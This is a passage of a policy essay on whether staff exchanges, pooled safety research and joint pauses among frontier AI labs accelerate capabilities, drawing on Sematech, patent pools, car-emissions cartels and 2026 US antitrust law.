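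Researchers also hear things that their own jobs don't require. Someone who works on jailbreaks may eat lunch with the team planning the next training run, or read an internal message about a failed experiment. A list of the files they had opened wouldn't show what they learned this way. This know-how goes out of date, though. A researcher who left in 2022 knew the RLHF recipe of that time but nothing about the large-scale training on checkable rewards that became central in 2025.

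### How much would a planned exchange add?

The more know-how already moves through ordinary hiring, the less time an exchange saves. Suppose an unwritten finding reaches a rival through new hires and other leaks after an average of $m$ months, and through a staff exchange after an average of $e$ months. If both happen at random and independently, at constant rates, the average wait with both routes open is

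$$\frac{1}{1/m + 1/e}$$

The table uses an exchange that would take 12 months on average to pass on the finding by itself.

| Average wait without an exchange | Average wait with one | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 3 months | 2.4 months | About 18 days |

The same exchange saves 16 months in the first row and less than three weeks in the last. These figures measure how much sooner the rival learns the finding, and the frontier would advance by less. If the exchange deals only with safety, many capability findings wouldn't pass through it. If one in five did, the average saving in the third row would fall from two months to about 12 days.

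Nobody has measured $m$ for frontier labs. Free movement under California law, high turnover and routine questions about past work suggest that it is short for simple facts, such as which of eight methods works. It may be much longer when few people move in the relevant direction. If SignalFire's ratios still hold, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would learn more about Anthropic from a balanced exchange than they do from hiring, while Anthropic would learn relatively little that its recruits couldn't already tell it.

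The number of people also matters. Suppose two labs each lend the other five researchers for six months, which amounts to five person-years of work. If 60 people a year move between the same labs and stay for two years each, one year's hiring provides 120 person-years. (These figures are invented.) In Singh and Agrawal's study, recruits themselves did almost half of the work that built on their earlier ideas, so a loan that ends after six months should also transfer less per person than a permanent move.

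However, a researcher on loan has some advantages over a recruit in moving know-how. A recruit stops learning about the old lab on the day they leave, and they have a legal duty not to reveal its secrets. Someone on loan can ask colleagues at their own lab how last week's experiment went, and can later return there with what they learned from the host. An exchange could therefore move more know-how per month than poaching does, particularly if the two labs put their strongest training experts on a joint project.

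An exchange may also lead to more poaching. After six months, the host knows how good a visiting researcher is, and the researcher knows whether they would like to work there. The labs can't simply promise never to recruit each other's staff. A promise limited to the people on loan might be easier to defend, since the Justice Department objected that the earlier pacts went further than any joint project needed. If two of the ten researchers in the example later joined their hosts for three years each, those moves would add six person-years, more than the exchange itself.

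## What happened when rivals in other industries pooled research?

Job changes are only one way firms learn from competitors. Economists have estimated how much companies gain from each other's research through all routes combined, and they have studied several cases in which competitors pooled their work.

### What firms learn without an agreement

In the 1988 model of joint research, a rival's work gives a firm useful knowledge but also takes business from it. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects in data on US firms. They judged how similar two companies' technology was by the fields they patented in, and how directly the companies competed by the industries they sold in. For example, a maker of medical scanners and a maker of game consoles might both patent image processing but share no customers.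 If one gains when the other does more research, the gain must come from knowledge.

They found that the knowledge effect was much larger than the other effect. Research was worth at least twice as much to the whole economy as to the firm that paid for it.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 US companies and data up to 2015. They estimate that an extra $100 of research raises a company's own output by about $14 a year and the output of all companies together by about $58. The 2013 estimates were $21 and $55. Of the $14, they attribute about $3.50 to the company becoming more productive and the rest to business taken from rivals.

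These returns cover every company with similar technology, so they don't give the spillover rate β between any two firms. But the same data allow a rough calculation for two firms that, like AI labs, use much the same technology and sell to the same customers. A 1 percent rise in research by firms with similar technology goes with a 0.32 percent rise in a company's market value, while a 1 percent rise in research by its product rivals goes with a fall of about 0.09 percent. An extra dollar of research by a close rival counts in both pools, but the average company's pool of related research is about twice as big as its pool of rivals' research, so the dollar raises the rivals' pool by about twice the percentage. After adjusting for this, the gain is 0.32 and the loss about 0.17, so the company gains overall from its rival's research.

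The answer reverses when Lucking and colleagues use only the changes in research that tax credits would predict, which guards against cases where a boom in some technology raised everyone's research and share prices together. The benefit falls to 0.10, while the harm stays at about 0.17. In the 1988 model, the dividing line is a β of one half. The estimates with and without the tax-credit restriction fall on opposite sides of that line, so three decades of data on American companies don't settle which side close rivals are usually on.

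Lucking and colleagues also measured how companies' research budgets respond to their rivals' research. Between 2010 and 2015, when a company's product rivals did 10 percent more research, the company spent about 0.8 percent more on its own research relative to its sales. In the late 1980s the response was close to zero. This is an average over many industries, most of them calmer than AI, but it suggests that companies usually respond to a rival's progress by doing slightly more research rather than giving up.

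### Sematech

In the 1980s American chipmakers were losing ground to Japan. Fourteen of them, including Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and Motorola, formed a joint research organisation called Sematech in 1987 and 1988. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes how it worked. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The Defense Department paid just under half of the roughly $200 million annual budget. Sematech could not sell chips, and members could still do any research they liked on their own.

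About 220 of Sematech's 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies, for 6 to 30 months. Several executives told government auditors that Sematech's technology spread most easily through personal contact. Intel, which paid Sematech about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better manufacturing.

At first Sematech bought equipment and experimented with it, aiming to shrink the lines on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns. It then shifted towards working with chipmakers' suppliers. It spent less than $30 million on projects with equipment makers in 1989, and about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that Sematech had given up on better chipmaking processes and was handing out grants to suppliers. The change makes sense if members were reluctant to share the processes they competed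 on. They all bought equipment, so they could all benefit from better machines without revealing how they used them.

Irwin and Klenow tested whether Sematech made its members spend more or less on research. Spending could have risen, by at most $100 million a year, if members committed one another to research that nobody would fund alone, or fallen if they used Sematech to avoid paying for the same experiments 14 times. Irwin and Klenow compared six members with 65 other companies and found that membership lowered research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales, or $300 million a year. That was about 12 percent of what the members would otherwise have spent, and 9 percent of all 71 companies' spending.

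This cut was relative to an estimate of what members would have spent without Sematech. Members' research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales after 1988, but non-members' rose more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 past and present members how Sematech had affected their total spending. Five replied, with three reporting no effect and two reporting a reduction.

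The size of the cut is doubtful. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reexamined the data and found that 12 of the 71 companies weren't directly involved in making chips. They also found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped the headings on two sets of results. When they reran one published estimate, a fall of 1.04 percentage points, they got 0.01. They added 46 companies and five more years of data, but their estimates remained imprecise and changed with the method. They concluded, with reservations, that Sematech probably reduced its members' spending somewhat.

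### How spending can fall while progress speeds up

Lower spending doesn't mean slower progress if each dollar buys more. Irwin and Klenow add a firm's own research to the value it gets from the joint programme and call the total effective research:

$$\text{effective research} = \text{own research} + (1+\lambda)\,\theta\,S$$

Here $S$ is the total that members pay in, $\lambda$ is the government's contribution per dollar from members, and $\theta$ is what a dollar of joint research is worth to one member, measured in dollars of its own research. If 14 equal members each pay 1 percent of sales and the government matches the total, the programme's budget equals 28 percent of one member's sales. If $\theta$ is 0.1, each member gets research worth 2.8 percent of its sales for the 1 percent it pays.

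The next table shows what a member can do with that gain. It uses Irwin and Klenow's figures for members' spending in 1991, which are 12 percent without Sematech and 10.6 percent with it.

| Percent of sales | Own research | Dues | Total spending | Effective research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Sematech | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Member keeps the whole saving | 9.2 | 1 | 10.2 | 12 |
| Member spends what Irwin and Klenow estimate | 9.6 | 1 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
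| Member keeps none of the saving | 11 | 1 | 12 | 13.8 |

In the third row, spending falls by 12 percent and effective research rises by 3 percent. But that rise depends on the invented value of $\theta$. If $\theta$ were about 0.086, the same cut would leave effective research unchanged, and if it were lower, members would have slowed down. Irwin and Klenow tried to measure the effect on productivity directly, but the figures varied too much from year to year to tell whether there was one.

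They interpret their results to mean that Sematech did not speed up research. They assume that joint projects replace projects members would have done themselves, so members get the same knowledge for less money. Flamm and Wang object that joint projects may instead make members' own projects worthwhile. Suppose two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects, at $10 million per project, before spending $20 million on a product of their own that would earn $45 million. Alone, each would spend $50 million and lose money, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $35 million and both go ahead. Sharing therefore raises their combined research spending from nothing to $70 million.

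Flamm and Wang add that a saving makes the industry more profitable, which attracts new firms that also do research. Over time, their research could make up for some of the cut by existing members.

### Did a shared roadmap speed up chips?

The American chip industry also began to publish a joint roadmap. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) reports an account of it by Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, who helped to run it. The roadmap set out how small the features on future chips should be, which technical problems stood in the way and what might solve them. The first edition was produced in a rush in 1992, partly to answer a government request for the industry's most urgent research needs. Updates followed in 1994 and 1997, and foreign companies took full part from 1999. By then about 200 people worked on it in the United States alone,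 almost half of them from chipmakers and about 30 percent from suppliers.

Around 1995, the chip industry began producing a new generation of chips every two years instead of about every three, and it kept that pace until about 2014. Each generation shrinks features to about 70 percent of their previous size, so roughly twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Over 12 years, the faster pace yields 64 times as many transistors in the same area, rather than 16 times as many. Some people in the industry credit Sematech and the roadmap for the speedup.

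A plan could plausibly have had this effect by getting every part of a new generation of chips ready at the same time. Each generation needs new printing machines, materials and measuring tools, and a chipmaker can't start until the last of them is ready. If four of five parts take 24 months and the fifth takes 36, the generation takes 36 months. Moving effort from the four to the fifth so that all are ready after 27 months saves nine months and need not cost anything extra. Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* describes chip innovation as coordinated and synchronised across engineering fields in roughly this way. The planning also affected what Sematech worked on. According to *International Technology Roadmaps*, early workshops identified the need to flatten the insulating layers between a chip's metal wiring, which led Sematech to concentrate on a polishing method for this.

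Sematech also tried to speed up the development of new chip technologies. Flamm and Wang report that its 1992 plan called for much less time between them. They speculate that this work may explain why members raised their research spending less than other chipmakers did in 1998, when the others had to spend heavily to catch up.

The timing suggests that the roadmap wasn't the main cause. Its working groups first identified the shorter cycle in 1998 and 1999, several years after it had begun, so they seem to have recorded the faster pace rather than set it. The pace also slowed again after 2014, when the industry still had a roadmap. Economists who study chip prices have pointed to fiercer competition between Intel and AMD in the years when the pace was faster, although that explains falling prices more directly than it explains shrinking transistors.

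Sematech's effect on suppliers is easier to believe. The IRDS (2023), the successor to the chip roadmap, describes Sematech as instrumental in restoring America's equipment makers. The roadmap's organisers are hardly neutral, but Sematech's members kept paying after government funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before, so they evidently thought the work was worth the money. It is still unclear whether chips arrived sooner because of Sematech, and a weaker dollar and a trade agreement with Japan also helped American chipmakers recover.

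### Research consortia in Japan

Sematech is a single case. In *Japanese Research Consortia*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998) studied a large sample of joint research programmes sponsored by the Japanese government. Companies that often took part spent more on research and got more out of it. The higher spending is the opposite of what Irwin and Klenow found at Sematech, and it fits Flamm and Wang's argument that joint projects can make a firm's own projects more worthwhile.

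*When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, a later paper by Branstetter and Sakakibara, compared programmes by counting members' patents in the technologies each programme was meant to advance, before, during and after it ran. Programmes did better when members had more to learn from one another, and best when they concentrated on basic research. There was weak evidence that they did worse when members competed for the same customers.

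These findings largely match what Katz predicted in 1986. But the studies measure members' research results and can't show whether a technology arrived sooner. A programme could increase its members' patenting while other companies, some of them abroad, still determined how fast the technology advanced.

### Patent pools and the Bell decree

In a patent pool, companies use a set of patents as if they owned them jointly, and usually license them as a package to others. Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser studied the first American one in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (2010). Singer and three other patent holders formed it in 1856 to end lawsuits over sewing machines, and it lasted until 1877. Patenting slowed as soon as the pool began and recovered only after it ended. The slowdown was greatest among the pool's members, even though the pool should have freed them to invent. Improvements in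 sewing machines' speed, measured in stitches per minute, followed the same pattern, so the companies weren't just patenting less of what they invented.

The result from a single pool could be a fluke, so Lampe and Moser later examined 20 industries that formed pools in the 1930s, when the US government largely tolerated them. Patenting fell by about 14 percent after a pool formed. The decline came from fields where the pool combined competing firms' patents on different ways of doing the same thing. Firms in such a pool have less reason to improve their own version, because they can already use the others'. This reason to slow down is weaker when the patents cover different parts of one product.

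Forced sharing worked better at Bell, which ran most of America's telephone system. To settle an antitrust suit in 1956, Bell agreed to license all its existing patents without charge, including many unrelated to telephones. Martin Watzinger and colleagues, in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), found a lasting rise in inventions that built on those patents, much of it from young and small companies. But the rise was only outside telecommunications equipment. Bell still controlled that market and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so an outsider with a better telephone exchange had almost no potential buyers.

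The decree also handed over work that Bell had already done. Bell could still charge reasonable fees for future patents, so it had a reason to keep inventing. But a sewing machine company had to consider how joining the pool would affect the rewards for its next improvement. The 1988 model suggests a similar difference between sharing existing secrets once and promising to share everything from then on.

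### What carries over to AI labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete more directly than many of Sematech's members did. Micron sold memory chips and Intel mostly sold processors, while IBM and Hewlett-Packard built computers and needed good chips for them. Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan of how share prices moved when Sematech announced technical results. Members that used chips in their own products gained a good deal, while members that only sold chips gained little. Google, which builds AI into its search engine and phones, is somewhat like IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to Intel, since cheaper or better AI for everyone also strengthens their competitors. They therefore have more reason to withhold whatever gives them an edge, likely including their training methods.

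There are also few labs. If three contribute equally with no subsidy, each gets the use of three dollars' worth of research for every dollar it pays in, so it gains only if a dollar of joint research is worth more than 33 cents of its own. The threshold for Sematech's members was less than 4 cents because there were 14 companies and the government contributed money. Joint research could meet the labs' higher threshold if it produced things they all need in nearly the same form, such as tests for knowledge of biological weapons or a secure design for research computers, but a way to train one company's model might not meet it.

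If pooling saves the labs money, they will probably put more of it back into research than the chipmakers did. A frontier lab that frees ten engineers from duplicate safety tests is unlikely to lay them off, since good engineers are scarce and every lab has more experiments planned than it can run. Some would stay on safety, and others would move to capability research. That puts the labs closer to the last row of the Sematech table, where spending stays the same and effective research rises the most.

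Japan's success with pooling basic research is harder to apply to AI labs. In chips or chemicals, years can pass between a basic finding and a product, so rivals can share the finding and still compete on the products they build from it. AI labs sometimes use a new finding in training within months. A basic study of how models represent goals, for example, is valuable to product teams almost at once if it also shows how to make an agent stick to a long task. Basic research benefited most from pooling in Japan, but it is also where AI safety work could do most to speed up capabilities, and rivals may be least willing to share it once they notice this.

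Sematech concentrated on a bottleneck that all its members faced. For the AI labs, an obvious shared bottleneck is chips, which most of them buy from Nvidia, although Google designs its own. Joint work to get more or better chips would speed up capability progress directly, but it isn't part of the labs' safety agreements. Those agreements cover two other shared problems, security and testing. Better solutions to these speed up capability progress only when security or testing is holding a lab back, as it was for OpenAI in August 2026.

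Outside audits could become another such bottleneck. Suppose three labs finish models in the same week, each model needs a six-week audit, and only one firm is qualified to do it. The last lab waits 12 weeks for its audit to start. If the labs jointly train two more firms, as Sematech built up its suppliers, that wait disappears and the last lab releases its model about three months earlier. The effect on capability progress would be smaller, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

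A standards body could also produce something like the chip roadmap, which might list the safeguards that models will need at each level of capability and estimate when the labs will reach each level. Companies that sell monitoring or security tools could then prepare in advance, and labs would have to wait for them less often. The same document could slow the labs down if they agreed not to pass a level before its safeguards were ready. The chip roadmap contained no such promise, so any company could go faster than the plan, and each knew from the published schedule what pace it had to beat.

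Sematech at first withheld new equipment from non-members for a year and its own knowledge for two. It dropped both rules after protests, although members could still get equipment six to nine months early. Its dues were hardest on small companies, some of which said they couldn't afford to join or to send their best engineers to Texas. A body that required expensive audits could put small AI developers at a similar disadvantage. That would slow progress at the frontier only if those developers would otherwise have overtaken the leaders or pushed them to hurry.

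The Bell case suggests that if the labs published all their safety methods, many small companies would build on them, often for purposes the labs had never considered. That would probably be good for safety and the economy, but a start-up that uses a published monitoring method to sell a safer medical assistant doesn't bring the next frontier model any closer.

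## What do antitrust cases show about rivals who cooperate on safety?

Antitrust authorities in the United States and Europe have accused carmakers of using joint work on cleaner exhaust to keep cars dirtier than they needed to be. In both cases, cars kept improving in other ways. Antitrust law now also limits what AI labs may agree on, and it restricts sharing research less than agreeing to slow development.

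### The smog case

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. The companies had worked together on air pollution since the early 1950s, and in 1955 they agreed to license their pollution-control patents to one another without royalties. The idea was that smog was a shared problem and no company should use it to gain an advantage. OpenAI's policy chief made a similar point when he compared the labs' talks to airlines helping each other on safety.

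The department's complaint alleged that the companies had also agreed to stop competing on pollution control. They would install new devices only from a date that suited them all, and they would limit publicity about their own research. They also allegedly assessed outside inventors' patents together, which made it harder for an inventor to get them to bid against each other.

The complaint described three delays. In 1961 the companies allegedly agreed that cars sold outside California wouldn't get a device that recycles engine fumes until the 1963 models, although it could have gone into the 1962 models. They then allegedly agreed to delay an improved version. In early 1964 they allegedly agreed to tell California that exhaust controls couldn't be ready before the 1967 models.

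California law gave carmakers a reason to coordinate. Once the state had certified two workable exhaust devices, new cars had to have one. A carmaker that developed a device early would therefore have imposed a cost on the whole industry, including itself. In June 1964 the state certified four devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers soon found that they could put their own controls on 1966 models.

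The case never went to trial. The companies denied wrongdoing and accepted a consent decree, a court order agreed by both sides, in October 1969. It barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging unpublished research on them, and it restricted joint statements to regulators. It also required them to license the pooled patents to anyone free of charge, but it imposed no fine.

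A grand jury had gathered evidence for many months, but no court evaluated it, so the three delays remain allegations. The allegation about exhaust controls is the most convincing, because the companies publicly changed their date as soon as outsiders had working devices. But even in that case, they allegedly wanted a delay of only about one model year.

### The diesel case

The evidence of collusion is stronger in the European case because the companies admitted their part. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had colluded on diesel exhaust cleaning between June 2009 and October 2014.

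Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. More AdBlue usually cleans the exhaust better, but the driver has to refill the tank more often or the carmaker has to find room for a bigger one. Suppose a car uses one litre per 1,000 kilometres to meet the legal limit. A 16-litre tank then lasts 16,000 kilometres. If the carmaker raises the dose by half, the tank lasts under 11,000 kilometres, and the car needs a 24-litre tank to keep the original range.

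At regular technical meetings, the companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges and exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. Each could then be confident that the others wouldn't clean their exhaust much beyond the legal minimum. They had the technology to do better, but according to the Commission they avoided competing on it.

Daimler revealed the cartel to the Commission and escaped a fine of about €727 million. Volkswagen paid about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. The Commission reduced the fines partly because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development. It found no sign that the companies had coordinated on the illegal software behind Volkswagen's separate emissions scandal. It had also suspected collusion over particle filters for petrol cars, but dropped that part of the case. BMW maintained that the talks hadn't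 influenced its products, and the Commission didn't estimate how much cleaner the cars would have been without the cartel. European law doesn't require such an estimate when an agreement has an anticompetitive purpose.

The Commission also told the companies that they could work together to standardise the opening for refilling the tank, set quality standards for AdBlue, and develop software for dosing it. They could share tools for cleaning exhaust as long as each company decided for itself how thoroughly to clean it.

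### Why rivals may prefer less safety

Competition can make companies more or less careful about safety, depending on whether they gain anything by being safer than their rivals. In the diesel case, competition could have made cars cleaner, but cooperation removed the pressure to improve them. The usual worry about AI is the opposite, that competition makes companies neglect safety.

Suppose, using invented figures, that cleaner exhaust costs a carmaker €50 per car. If only one of two carmakers offers it, that company gains €80 per car in extra business and the other loses €80. A company deciding alone is €30 better off offering cleaner exhaust, whatever its rival does, so both offer it. The gains then cancel out, and each is €50 worse off than if neither had offered it. If they decided together, they would choose the dirtier exhaust. If cleaner exhaust won only €20 of business, neither would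 offer it even when deciding alone, and an agreement would change nothing.

This also explains why the 1988 model of joint research doesn't fit the smog case. In that model, full cooperation speeds up progress because each improvement raises the firms' combined profits. Pollution controls mostly benefited people who weren't buying the car, so improving them lowered the firms' combined profits.

Customers notice when an AI agent deletes their files, so labs that cooperate to prevent this can all sell a better product. Customers are less likely to reward a lab for reducing the risk that somebody else uses its model to build a biological weapon. A lab might still gain from doing more than its rivals to reduce such risks, for instance because regulators or large clients trust it more. If labs agreed not to go beyond a common standard, they would remove that reward.

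A common standard doesn't by itself stop a lab from doing more. If the labs' proposed standards body required six weeks of testing before release, a cautious lab could still test for ten. The danger comes when the labs also agree, openly or in private, that six weeks is enough. The White House Accord's regular meetings to set best practices could produce either a minimum or an agreement that the minimum is enough, much like the German carmakers' technical meetings.

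A pact to limit safety work would free some staff and computing power for capability research. In Gan's calibration, removing even a 20 percent monitoring overhead would save a month at most. The pact could harm safety considerably while barely speeding up capabilities. It might even slow capabilities down if labs wouldn't train or release models without better safeguards. By contrast, carmakers in the 1960s could sell cars whether or not the exhaust was clean, so slow progress on pollution didn't hold up anything else.

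### Can safety justify an agreement not to compete?

US antitrust law rests mainly on the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, so a good purpose is no defence.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered whether public safety could excuse a restraint on competition. The society's ethics code prevented members from competing on price by forbidding them to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work that made buildings dangerous.

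The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, so a company can't defend itself by arguing that competition in its own industry is harmful. An exception for dangerous products would leave little of the law in force because, as the Court pointed out, a great many products can be dangerous, including cars, drugs and aircraft parts.

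Safety is still relevant under the ruling. Two labs that develop a better test for deception can argue that the test benefits competition by giving customers more reliable models. Labs that agree to delay their next models have a harder case to make, because they would be arguing that people are better off without that competition.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and most of the people at risk aren't parties to any sale. But to find out, a company's lawyers would have to recommend years of litigation, with the risk of triple damages and separate suits by customers and state governments.

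### What the research acts protect

Congress gave joint research more protection in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, when American companies feared Japanese competition. The act's supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back technology. A 1993 amendment extended the act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

The act requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, they also avoid triple damages. If a court found that a venture had cost customers $100 million, the members would normally owe $300 million. Members who had notified the agencies would owe only $100 million, plus interest and legal costs.

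Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, says that a well-drafted safety venture could qualify, because the act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. The act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, and it generally excludes agreements that limit what members research on their own. Labs could therefore use it to build a safety test together, but not to protect a promise to halt a training run if a model failed the test.

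The act suits planned projects better than quick exchanges. Just Security points out that researchers who find a dangerous flaw may want to call their counterparts at another lab that day. They usually won't have a formal contract to notify anyone about.

### The law for AI labs in late 2026

Until recently, companies could also rely on the 2000 guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration. One zone covered joint research if at least three other independent groups were able and motivated to do similar research, unless the agreement was illegal per se.

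The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance, and the Justice Department (2026) later extended the comment deadline to 21 May. In July the agencies were still working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In mid-November, antitrust experts still spoke of AI safety guidance as something the agencies might provide.

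Several organisations used the inquiry to ask for help with AI. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, wants the agencies to presume that genuine AI research ventures are good for competition if they stick to research, testing and similar work. The labs' lawyers might welcome that, but it would not help the labs agree to a pause.

The most ambitious proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced by Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican. It would exempt two things from antitrust law:

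- exchanging information or assistance about certain security risks, where assistance can include software, hardware, data and staff;
- agreeing to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce those risks.

The risks include theft by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control. Self-improving AI also counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of the other harms. Labs could therefore agree to pause because of such AI, but not merely because they feared unemployment.

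Companies claiming the exemption would have to prove they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit its use for purposes other than security. Companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice only before a joint delay, and the notice would stay confidential. The department could ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

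Bob Latta, a House Republican who also backed the bill, proposed a similar exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

Felstead suggests several other routes. Congress could extend the research act to limits on output that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. It could also create an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on its 2015 exemption for cybersecurity. The agencies could reissue their guidelines with explicit protection for safety research, or invite labs to submit plans for a business review, in which the Justice Department explains how it would apply the law to a proposal.

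An exemption that covered only information would mainly help labs share research, while a change to the research act would also help them slow down. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires labs to stop at certain levels of capability, since companies that obey a legal command aren't conspiring, but also thinks it the least likely in the near term.

### How the law favours sharing over slowing down

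The next table compares the main options. Its middle column is a rough judgement because the effect of sharing depends on what labs share and how they respond.

| Arrangement | Likely effect on capability progress | Position under US antitrust law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint safety research, with the agencies notified | None or slightly faster | Rule of reason, without triple damages |
| Informal exchange of safety findings | None or slightly faster | Usually rule of reason, with triple damages possible |
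| One lab slows down on its own | Slower if that lab is leading | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab hires the same auditor, whose findings can trigger a pause | Slower | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but still risky |
| Labs promise each other to pause | Slower | Possibly illegal per se |
| A law makes every lab pause | Slower | Little risk |

Speed counts in a collaboration's favor under the rule of reason. The 2000 guidelines listed getting products to market faster among the benefits of collaboration. A lab defending a joint project in court would therefore want to show that the project brought better models to customers sooner, not that it delayed them. Someone worried about acceleration would draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

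Labs will trust a pause more if it has written terms, inspections and penalties for cheating, but these also increase the legal risk because they help a prosecutor prove that an agreement exists. Labs could avoid this by watching each other and slowing down independently, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. US law doesn't forbid companies to react to what they see rivals doing. However, this restraint is fragile if labs can't see one another's training runs.

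An agreement between labs to delay releases can raise legal questions even when it gives the government more time to check a model. Just Security describes an executive order that called for a voluntary 30-day government review before release. If several labs wanted to offer a longer review but each feared falling behind, they might have to agree on one, and a court could treat that agreement as a limit on output.

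OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with certain projects and help them instead, which raises a similar problem. Felstead argues that the other project would presumably have to accept the help, and the two companies might then have made an illegal agreement to reduce output. The help could speed up the leading project, but the promise to stop competing is more exposed to a lawsuit.

Antitrust law also discourages some sharing. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a main reason for not working together more. Felstead thinks such worries may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic used only released models when they tested each other's systems in 2025. So current law probably prevents some exchanges that would slightly speed up capabilities, as well as agreements that could slow them down much more.

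How much antitrust law speeds up AI progress depends on whether labs would otherwise have slowed down together. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months. None did, which Felstead attributes to a lack of confidence that others would follow. Antitrust law matters more now that the heads of several labs have endorsed a slowdown, but the labs would still have to agree on terms and find a way to check compliance.

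### A lawsuit over slower progress

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a suit filed in California on 18 September 2026. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google endorsed Dario Amodei's essay. They say the agreement makes their subscriptions less valuable.

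The plaintiffs object to private agreement among rivals. They accept that any company may slow down on its own, and according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. The companies' public statements may not amount to a private agreement, since an executive can support the idea of a slowdown without promising to take part.

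Even if a court found an agreement, the subscribers would have to show how much it harmed them. They would need to estimate how good the models would have been without it, which is like estimating counterfactual acceleration, except that the effect is a slowdown. That would be difficult here because OpenAI released a stronger model in November and had paused some of its training in August for its own reasons.

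### Is present law good enough?

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks AI labs have more room to cooperate than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests. Miller's *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes that offer different amounts of protection and oversight.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, asked experts for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most of these experts also saw no need for Congress to create an exemption, and the most common answer was that the agencies should offer guidance instead. The Chamber didn't publish a count of the answers or say who gave them, so they show what this group of specialists thought, but not how the whole profession divides.

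Their reasons differed. One thought a standards organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, because the major developers had shown that they lacked the incentives to keep models safe. A third worried that if agencies could excuse harm to competition for the sake of safety, they would soon be asked to excuse it for other social goals. The third also thought the *Professional Engineers* ruling might forbid such balancing.

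Writing in Just Security, people who helped develop the proposal behind the Senate bill reply that guidance wouldn't be enough. Guidance describes what federal agencies intend to do, but it doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing. In 2014, the agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cybersecurity threats. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later.

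This argument is strongest for agreements to slow down. For ordinary safety research, the 1984 act already limits damages in private lawsuits, and guidance could reassure researchers who want to exchange findings quickly. Neither the act nor guidance would make it legally safe for labs to sign an agreement to pause. The Chamber's panel therefore preferred a policy that would mostly make sharing easier, even though the question it considered was about slowing down.

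### Who would an exemption protect?

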